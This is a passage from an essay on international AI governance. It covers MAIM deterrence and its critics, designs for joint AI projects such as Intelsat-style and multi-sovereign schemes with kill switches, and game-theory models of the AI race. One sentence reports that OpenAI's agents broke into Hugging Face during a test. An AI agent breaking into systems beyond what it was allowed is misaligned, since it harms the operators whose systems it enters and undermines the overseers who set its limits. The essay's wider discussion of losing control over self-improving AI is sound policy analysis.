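MAIM differs from treaty enforcement, even under a treaty that allows force as a last resort, because parties to a treaty agree on a rule and on how to establish a breach. Under MAIM, each state can decide for itself when a foreign project has become intolerable, and it can act against a country that made no such agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja justify this as self-defence and say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. That would stretch existing law, since the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model would be hard to classify as one.

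Under MAIM, Arland's mistake about the smelter might lead it to cut the smelter's power supply instead of secretly training a model, and its rival would then have to decide whether to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja say the basic form of MAIM needs no new treaty, but they leave room for one and want talks, inspections and an agreed sequence of responses. Once governments can see and disable each other's projects, a promise to stop becomes much easier to enforce. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to build verification they would otherwise put off.

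### Red lines that nobody can see

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing a red line, and it must be possible to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The party making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened harm must exceed what the rival would gain by crossing the line, and the rival must respond to incentives.

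Abecassis thinks MAIM fails mainly because of its red line. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the trigger, but a government that waits for it has very little time to respond. AI research also becomes automated gradually. If AI does a fifth of a company's research this spring, a quarter by summer and a third by autumn, no single increase looks like a reason for war. Amodei describes this kind of change in his account of 2026, in which AI sped up its own development over several months.

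Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "enough", and no attacker has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is obvious, while a government may need good spies inside a company to learn how much of its research is automated.

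Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of attack to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular because a government is supposed to make the threat once a rival crosses a line, but it can't tell that the line has been crossed without the inspections the threat is meant to secure. He would draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor from abroad. Like MIRI's draft treaty, this would hold back advanced AI altogether.

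### Could sabotage work without starting a war?

The computer worm Stuxnet, the best-known example of digital sabotage, damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. An AI developer whose model was damaged could restore it from an earlier copy. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both countries but never halted AI development, even when they used missiles.

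A delay may not be enough to deter a government that sees world dominance as the prize. Deterring it would take a threat of wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers protect their projects well against hackers, only the threat of missiles remains. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that even this threat would be credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

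Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. In their view, governments will be tempted to attack anyway, so they should warn each other and start with small steps. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival, because protecting a project against it takes money and time away from research.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the race would otherwise be calm, but Mazarr thinks official threats would make matters worse. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while each stays close to the frontier and makes its own systems harder to destroy.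 *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry and warns that an all-out race would endanger American security.

Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make them harder to attack but also harder for treaty inspectors to count. The plan also assumes that superintelligence will arrive slowly and unevenly, so that no country suddenly gains a decisive lead, but Amodei's account of the summer casts some doubt on that assumption.

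In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely deterrence is to happen, assuming the United States is in the lead. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be disempowered by American superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then carry out sabotage severe enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but a result that depends on several fairly likely steps can still be unlikely. A 25% chance of a slowdown is also a poor substitute for a treaty if the other 75% includes wars that the threats helped to start.

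### AI as ordinary technology

If AI resembles electricity or the internet, governments may need neither a race nor a treaty. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI does resemble these technologies and rejects the view of it as something like a separate species, while accepting that it may transform society. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

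Their strongest argument is that inventions take time to have effects. A review on the law site Jotwell gives a legal example. A better language model is an invention, and a research tool built on it is a product, but the tool changes the law only after firms adopt it widely. On this account, most progress in generative AI so far has been invention. An army would also have to buy a new system, test it, train with it and learn when to distrust it. A country whose models were six months ahead might therefore gain very little before its rivals caught up. If so, there would be no decisive advantage to race for, and its rivals would have no reason to bomb its data centres.

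The case of the chatbot that mistook a ship's cargo for nuclear material is consistent with this. Models can write fluent intelligence reports, but a navy can't yet rely on them.

Better models alone don't refute the view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* recounts that GPT-5, a disappointing release, brought Narayanan and Kapoor's essay new readers. They found this strange and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product changed their minds. By the same reasoning, an impressive model in 2026 doesn't show that armies and hospitals will adopt AI quickly.

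But AI research is an exception to slow adoption. A frontier developer invents the model, builds the tools and uses them itself, so it doesn't have to persuade thousands of law firms or wait for a defence ministry to approve a purchase. The speed-up Amodei described happened inside companies like his. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them.

The ordinary-technology view has therefore become less convincing in 2026 on the danger that most worries treaty drafters, that people will lose control of AI systems that build their successors. It still gives a fairly strong reason to doubt that a small lead in models gives a country power over everyone else. A government that shares this doubt could conclude that the risk of slowing automated AI research is acceptable, since it would lose less by finishing second.

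## The case for developing advanced AI jointly or sharing it

A government worried about a rival's AI project can race it, threaten it or sign a treaty, but in each case it has to guess what the rival is building. Supporters of joint development propose that several states own or govern one project, with people from each state inside it. They argue that a state with a share in the technology has less to fear from staying in an agreement and less to gain by leaving, and that no single state would end up in control.

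Katzke and Futerman's payoffs show roughly how a stake in a rival's project could help. In one version, racing alone is worth 9 points to a country, both sides holding back is worth 10, and both racing is worth 1. A country that holds back while its rival races gets nothing, so it should hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. Now suppose it owns a stake that would give it half a point if it held back and the rival raced. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 9*p* + (1 − *p*), so the country needs only about 33% confidence. But the stake is worthless if the rival can cancel it, so a joint project has to protect the weaker partners' stakes even when the strongest partner no longer wants to share.

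### The 1946 plan to own the dangerous work

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. After seven weeks of study, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It rejected the obvious plan, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check compliance.

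The consultants objected to relying on inspection because peaceful and military work look alike. A reactor built for electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If countries ran their own reactors and promised not to divert the plutonium, inspectors would have to establish what each country intended to do with it. The consultants also thought that a ban resting only on national good faith and policing would encourage secret evasion.

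The consultants wanted a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium mines and run every reactor that could make bomb material. A mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light" in itself, even without evidence of how the owner meant to use the ore. The agency would also do its own research, including on weapons. The consultants expected an agency that only policed others to fall behind the technology within a few years, and doubted that it could recruit good scientists. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if it collapsed.

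A similar rule for AI would make any large cluster of chips outside the joint project a violation, whatever its owner was computing. Arland would still have needed to find out whether the building in the desert held chips or molten aluminium, but if it held chips, there would have been no argument about their purpose. The rule suits AI less well than uranium, because companies use the same chips for a lot of ordinary work, and an agency that owned all the large clusters would own much of the world's computing.

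Under the plan, the United States would disclose its knowledge in stages. It would not have to stop making bombs when the agency opened, and it would decide when to stop. These terms were a weakness of the plan, but Acheson's committee, which sponsored the consultants, presented them as a selling point in the letter that accompanied the report.

### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that he had refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants who drafted the plan and had toughened it. Under his version, violators would face swift punishment that no Security Council member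 could veto, possibly including atomic attack. Private companies would keep the mines, and the process would start with a survey of Soviet resources.

Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, which at the time meant the United States would disarm. Each government would punish violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto would stay.

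The survey was probably Moscow's best reason to refuse. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium deposits. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The United States could have taken the information, stopped the process and kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. They think the official veto, which took up much of Baruch's argument, hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, up to and including war.

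In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any of several causes would probably have been enough to produce the failure. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to an enemy that already had the bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to defend Europe against the larger Soviet army, and expected their monopoly to last for years, but it ended in August 1949. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and neither had paused its atomic programme.

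A Soviet official who sincerely wanted international control could have refused Baruch's terms out of reasonable fear, but historians doubt that Moscow was sincere. They think the Soviet government knew that Washington would find Gromyko's plan as unacceptable as Moscow found Baruch's.

The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) takes this as a sign that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. This is only one case, though, and Zaidi and Dafoe list some differences that make cooperation on AI easier and others that make it harder. Today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and their relations are less zero-sum. But private companies lead AI development,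 and nobody can yet see a level at which more AI stops being useful, whereas extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack.

### Four things that people call sharing

Suppose that a joint project has built a model that designs new medicines, and Estavia, which never signed the treaty, wants a share. The project could offer it any of the following:

- **Joint control:** a vote on whether to train a more powerful model, and on what rules it must follow.
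- **Shared benefits:** cheap use of the model, or part of the profits.
- **Shared safety research:** the methods that the project's engineers use to test the model and keep it under control.
- **Open release:** the model's weights, which Estavia could run and modify on its own computers.

These offers address different fears. Cheap access may be enough if Estavia is afraid of poverty, but only a vote or the means to stop the project addresses a fear that it will build something uncontrollable. A country with the weights can keep using the model after its partners fall out with it, but it has no say over the next model.

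Benefits are the easiest of the four to extend to a rival, since the rival can receive them without seeing how the model works. In the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller includes technology-sharing agreements among the inducements that could make a country less inclined to attack another's AI project. China's governance proposals similarly link safety to access. A benefit works as an inducement only if the country would lose it by defecting, so the project needs to be able to cut off access or payments.

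### Five designs for AI

| Design | Owner | Who votes | Where the computers are | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World monopoly | An international agency | Governments, perhaps with companies | Sites under the agency's control | All members, on agreed terms |
| CERN-like laboratory | Member states | Member states | One or more shared laboratories | Members, and others if it publishes |
| Intelsat model | Governments and investors, with 52% for the US | Governments, by size of stake | Half in the US, half in other founding states | Investors, and countries that follow the rules |
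| Open global investment | Shareholders anywhere | Shareholders, by class of share | Mainly the host country, some abroad | Shareholders, and governments through tax |
| Multi-sovereign project | An agency of member states | Members, with a minority able to order a halt | A few closely monitored sites | Members, with quotas that reflect population and need |

**A world monopoly** is the option closest to the 1946 plan. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If that pattern holds, governments may find it easier to own advanced AI together than to go without it. A monopoly would require the United States, China and every company to give up their own frontier projects. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* proposes an agency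 backed by the UN, the engineering association IEEE, governments and companies. The ten challenges it discusses include getting countries to cooperate and the centralisation of power. Centralisation becomes a bigger problem if the agency does get countries to cooperate.

**A CERN-like laboratory** would be modelled on the particle physics centre near Geneva, where each member state has one vote. Governments would have to find what could be hundreds of billions of dollars, and companies would lose staff and prestige to a public rival. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, considers theft a formidable problem. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.) CERN can employ physicists from all over the world because nobody is harmed if they take its findings home. An AI laboratory with equally international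 staff could have a dangerous model stolen before anyone had made it safe. The laboratory also wouldn't stop anyone else from building AI, unless governments separately agreed to close their national projects.

**The Intelsat model** takes its name from the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recounts how the United States shared control of a technology it could have built alone. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to allow ground stations. Under the interim agreement of 1964, it had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed votes worth another 12.5% from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For a few of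 those decisions, this additional requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

Intelsat's satellite network covered the globe by 1969. The United States had obtained its strong position in Intelsat by promising to renegotiate, and it accepted a cap of 40% of the votes when a permanent agreement took effect in 1973. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States might refuse to make the same promise about AI if it expected its lead to grow. Satellites were also easier to share because armed forces could build their own, whereas a joint AI project's main product would itself be useful for military planning and cyberattacks.

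Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this precedent. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They were chosen for their existing intelligence ties or their place in the chip supply chain. The founders would hire one or more companies to develop AI, and members would promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its approval. That limit is a thousand times the cap Scher and colleagues propose.

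The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Investors could buy 23%, but companies would get no votes. The last 10% would go to countries that obey the training limit and don't attack members. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among those countries and half by population.

With 52% of the votes, the United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what values to build into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The United States could block these alone, and any four of the other founders could block them together. Countries that joined later could not, because they would have at most 33% of the votes, just under the third needed to block.

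Washington would therefore keep most of the control, but it could not make the largest decisions alone. Every founding government would have access to kill switches, so America's allies could switch off data centres on American soil. The project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, if engineers can make that work, and six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. These measures are meant to protect against the United States taking over the data centres once the project succeeds.

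China would give up much more and get much less in return. If nearly every country were in good standing, China's free share would be about 0.9% of the equity. A board seat requires more than 1%, so China would have to buy more equity to get one. It would also get cheap access to some models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused the terms would lose all AI-related trade with members. Chinese leaders would probably see this as the permanent second place that Salib expects them to reject.

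Supporters of a slowdown may also object to the plan, because the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill is willing to accept AGI arriving sooner because a project far ahead of its competitors could stop at dangerous moments. His main doubts are that such a regime has little precedent, that committees may make worse decisions than companies, and that a monopoly may concentrate too much power compared with well-regulated private development.

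**Open global investment** would leave AI with companies and let people and governments everywhere buy shares. Bostrom presents it as a modest change from the present. Rival governments could each own perhaps up to 20% of a company, which would give them a reason to want it to succeed. The host country, presumably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

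Bostrom argues that property rights are a safer basis for such promises than treaties, and cites Britain's experience with the atomic bomb. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on atomic energy, including after the war. Once the bomb worked, Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, but the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, including a foreigner's shares.

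Compensation would protect the investors' money but not their influence. If Washington seized the company just before it built superintelligence, a foreign government might receive a fair price for its shares and still face the danger that led it to buy them. As physical protection, Bostrom would also place some data centres abroad and give other countries a joint means of shutting down the rest.

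The objection Bostrom discusses at greatest length is that rivals might buy shares and build their own AI anyway. He concedes that they might, since the host could refuse to export its best models, but he thinks they would have even more reason to build their own if the United States nationalised the work. He also compares inequality of ownership on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. Current stock ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, and a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. Both are extremely unequal, and the poorest countries would have almost no say under either. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic objected to rewarding founders and investors whose companies had, in the reader's view, made the world more dangerous.

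**A multi-sovereign project** would give member states the power to stop the agency and one another. Most frontier chips would sit in a few remote data centres. Bostrom describes a mechanism that could be used here. Each country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, whose computers run only while enough messages arrive. With twelve countries, a shutdown would require eight to withhold their messages if the minimum were five, or four if the minimum were nine.

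Supporters of the multi-sovereign design favour a low threshold for a shutdown, perhaps about 30% of members, so that a majority couldn't protect a dangerous project. In extreme cases, a state could also bomb a facility, which is one reason to build the facilities far from cities. A fearful government like Arland's could look for three allies and stop the machines instead of racing in secret. But four members could also threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute, and the threat would grow more serious as economies came to depend on the computers.

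Members would have to give up national control of their most advanced computing. For the United States, this is a larger sacrifice than any other design requires, except the world monopoly. The objection that the design's supporters take most seriously is the danger of concentrated power. They answer that competition would concentrate power anyway, in the hands of whoever was least careful, and that a central project is safer because its members can halt it.

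### Open release and OpenAI's change of mind

Anyone who has a model's weights can share it without a treaty by publishing them. When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, its founders said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and that they would encourage their researchers to publish. Musk, one of the founders, argued at the time that the best protection against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI, because then no small group would have it to themselves.

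The commitment to publish weakened within weeks. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote to colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from the results, and he thought OpenAI did not have to share the science.

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. That year it also withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, citing possible misuse. It offered GPT-3 in 2020 only as a paid service. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training compute secret, citing competition and safety. In August 2025 it again published the weights of new language models, but kept those of its strongest models private.

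OpenAI has dropped its commitment to open release, but there is still a case for it. A hospital or a small country that has a model's weights can keep using the model even if the developer raises its prices or a foreign government orders the developer to cut off access. Chinese companies have published many of the open models that now compete with Anthropic's. But countries with the same weights can have very different numbers of chips. One with a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many copies, and is better placed to train the next model. Also, once weights are published, nobody can take them back from a terrorist who has downloaded them.

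*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016), which appeared soon after OpenAI's launch, describes openness about safety methods and a developer's goals as plausibly good for both people alive today and future generations. But openness about source code and scientific results could make the final stage of a race closer, and a developer with rivals just behind it may feel unable to use any safety method that takes time.

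## Why parties that mean well may still defect

A developer that skips a slow safety method because rivals are close behind may sincerely want everyone to slow down. Similarly, two governments can both want a treaty to last and still break it, because neither can tell from its own good intentions what the other will do.

### How much confidence compliance takes

Suppose Arland and one rival have signed the cap on training runs, and each outcome is worth this much to Arland:

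| | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Arland complies | 4 | 0 |
| Arland defects | 3 | 2 |

Arland would most like both sides to keep the treaty, even if it could get ahead by cheating. But if it complies while its rival trains in secret, it falls behind and the dangerous models exist anyway. The rival faces the same payoffs. This is an assurance problem, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

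Let *p* be the probability that the rival complies. Complying is worth 4*p* to Arland, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Complying is at least as good only when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. If Arland is only 60% confident, complying is worth 2.4 and defecting 2.6. Arland therefore defects, even though it wants to keep the treaty and thinks its rival will probably comply.

The rival faces the same choice, so Arland must also consider whether the rival trusts it. Suppose Arland sees a 20% chance that the rival signed intending to cheat, and a 20% chance that a sincere rival would defect for fear that Arland will. The chance that the rival complies is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, just below what Arland needs to comply itself. If both governments reason this way, they will both defect even though each signed in good faith.

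More signatories make this harder. In the treaty with twenty states, if a single defector could ruin the result for Arland, all nineteen others would have to comply. Arland would need each of them to be about 98% reliable, assuming they decide independently. But few states could build frontier AI in secret, so Arland would have to rely on far fewer than nineteen.

If the payoff for defecting alone rises from 3 to 5, defecting is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Complying is then better only if *p* exceeds 2, which is impossible because *p* is a probability. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Inspections alone can't rescue the treaty here, because if Arland had proof that its rival was complying, it could defect and collect the 5.

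A penalty can turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance problem. If a defector has a 50% chance of being caught and would then lose 3 points, the expected penalty is 1.5. Defecting alone is then worth 3.5 and defecting together is worth 0.5, so Arland complies if 4*p* ≥ 0.5 + 3*p*, or *p* ≥ 1/2. This assurance problem is easier than the one before. If the expected penalty were below 1, Arland would still do better by defecting, whatever the value of *p*.

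The 50% confidence threshold assumes that somebody will still punish Arland if its rival has defected too. If the penalty applies only to a lone defector, Arland needs 80% confidence instead. The penalty is likely to be limited in this way in an agreement between two great powers, because once both have defected there may be nobody left to punish them.

### Which game the AI race is

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described AI labs' situation in July 2026 as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which any lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, uses the same term for American and Chinese military AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a single-shot prisoner's dilemma and finds that the two countries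 end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would give them the most economic growth.

The danger of slowing down alone doesn't show which of Arland's two games countries are playing, though, because complying alone is worth 0 in both. The games differ in whether a country would race if it knew that its rival had stopped.

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is "the rational choice for each state". In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) adds the condition that each side be sufficiently confident that the other is constrained. In Arland's terms, they are right as long as racing alone is worth less than 4. That value depends on how dangerous a government thinks the technology is and how much it expects to gain by finishing first.

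*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the think tank RAND, puts both beliefs into one model. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and one of them will build artificial general intelligence first. Being first is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm *c*, because a rushed system endangers everyone. If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but adds the expected harm *c*.

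Suppose winning is worth 10 points (*A*), losing is worth 2 (*B*), and accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning by 0.25 (*x*), from 50% to 75%. That increase is worth 2 points. If the expected harm is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, where mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable. Mutual racing is stable because a country whose rival has already accelerated will suffer the harm anyway, so it may as well try to win.

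Under Abraham and colleagues' payoffs, the confidence a country needs in its rival equals the gain from accelerating divided by the harm. If the gain is 2, the country needs 80% confidence when the harm is 2.5, 50% when it is 4 and 20% when it is 10. A government that takes the danger more seriously can therefore tolerate more doubt about its rival. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. If Arland puts the harm at 4 and its rival puts it at 1.5, Arland wants an agreement with a country that, by its own estimate, would gain by breaking it.

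*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, asks how likely disaster must be before an agreement can hold. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it, there is some probability of disaster for everyone, and otherwise the builder wins. Let *W* be how good winning is and *D* how bad disaster is. Building alone stops being worthwhile when the probability of disaster reaches

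$$\frac{W}{W + D}$$

The threshold for the risk of disaster is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses when both sides hold back.

This is a good answer to people who think that fear of losing makes agreement impossible. But losing still affects how much assurance a country needs. At the crossover point it needs complete certainty, and the requirement falls only as the danger rises. When disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and each side has an even chance in a race, the same payoffs give these thresholds:

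| Chance of disaster | Confidence needed if losing is as bad as winning is good | Confidence needed if losing is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |

Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but race anyway, because everyone shares the risk and only the winner gets the prize. But a country that takes the risk is in no less danger because others share it. The argument works if the rival is going to race regardless, in which case the race is the bad outcome of an assurance problem, which better information might have prevented.

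### Leads, deadlines and changing beliefs

Some countries may be further along than others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman to include such differences. In the model, a country can race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe, which slows it down but doesn't stop it from winning.

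In one version of the model, two countries are tied in the race and the winner gets all the benefits. Their choices depend on the ratio of how bad losing control of the AI would be to how good a safe win would be. Below a ratio of about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both would pause if each trusted the other to do so. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. If the runner-up keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9, so restraint is easier when there is less to gain from finishing first.

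A large lead creates a different problem, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries pause, and loss of control is 2.5 times as bad as winning is good, the leader does best to pause even if its rival races. The rival then does best to race, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Assurance doesn't help here, because the rival isn't afraid of being cheated.

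An article in Lawfare argues that a close contest makes a truce more sensible, and the formulas from Roussel and colleagues partly support this. A mutual pause between equals is stable once loss of control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. With the 88% lead, loss of control must be about 3.6 times as bad, because the follower has less to lose by gambling. But equals who don't fear the technology that much are the most tempted to sprint.

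In a prisoner's dilemma that repeats without a known end, each player can deter the other from cheating by threatening to stop cooperating. Abraham and colleagues point out that artificial general intelligence would end the game. If it has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a country can expect about nine more years of benefits from cooperating, and has a lot to lose by cheating. If the chance is 50%, the country can expect only one more year. An agreement that depends on such threats gets weaker as artificial general intelligence gets closer, unless the countries also come to fear it more.

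There are some signs that governments take the risk from advanced AI seriously. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that AI improving itself explosively could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Roussel and colleagues also think that governments' perception of the risk has risen, but part of their evidence is Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The US government has sent mixed signals since then. Kratsios has dismissed existential risk, but jacquesthibs quotes Trump as saying that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

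People disagree just as much about what there is to win. Another Lawfare article argues that AI has no finish line comparable to the first moon landing. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misjudge China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

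So whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how each government judges the danger and the value of winning. A government that shares Amodei's estimate of the danger, and thinks the harm of disaster would far outweigh the benefit of winning, faces an assurance problem. One that thinks the danger is negligible faces a prisoner's dilemma or may simply prefer to race, and evidence that its rival is complying won't change its mind.

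### When one optimist is enough

In all of these models, a country defects because of what it expects others to do. Belmark, the convinced party, defects because it thinks its own training run is safe, so if it is mistaken, the mistake is about the technology.

Suppose ten developers are each considering whether to hand their research over to AI entirely, and that doing so is in fact unsafe. Each developer wants what is best for the world, examines the evidence independently, and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the step is safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%.

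*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse. If *N* parties can each take a step alone, and each has an independent probability *p* of wrongly deciding to take it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased towards optimism, because the most favourable estimate decides what happens, and the more estimates there are, the further the highest is likely to be from the truth. As *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains, the winner of an auction may similarly have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

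The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block something good. If a treaty needs all twenty signatories to ratify it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the treaty has an 88% chance of failing.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which asks a well-meaning party to become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to follow it:

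- **Collective deliberation:** the parties share their data and reasoning, in the hope of settling the disagreement. This can be slow, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous to share. People may also go on disagreeing after they have heard everything.
- **Adjusting one's own estimate:** before acting, a party asks what its estimate would be worth if everyone else had decided against the step, since only then does its own choice make the difference. A sensible bidder lowers its bid for the same reason.
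- **Moral deference:** a party goes along with the group's decision even if it still thinks the group is wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the size of this adjustment in a simple case. The true values of possible projects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each party's estimate has an error with the same standard deviation. A party acting alone should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two parties, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Belmark could make this adjustment without revealing its secrets, but it would have to know roughly how many others had looked at the same step and declined.

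Deference needs a rule for what counts as the group's decision. For the ten developers, if each is equally likely to misjudge a safe step and an unsafe one, the rules compare like this:

| Who must judge the step safe | Chance that an unsafe step goes ahead | Chance that a safe step is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 65% | Almost zero |
| At least three | 7% | Almost zero |
| At least six | 0.015% | 0.16% |
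| All ten | Almost zero | 65% |

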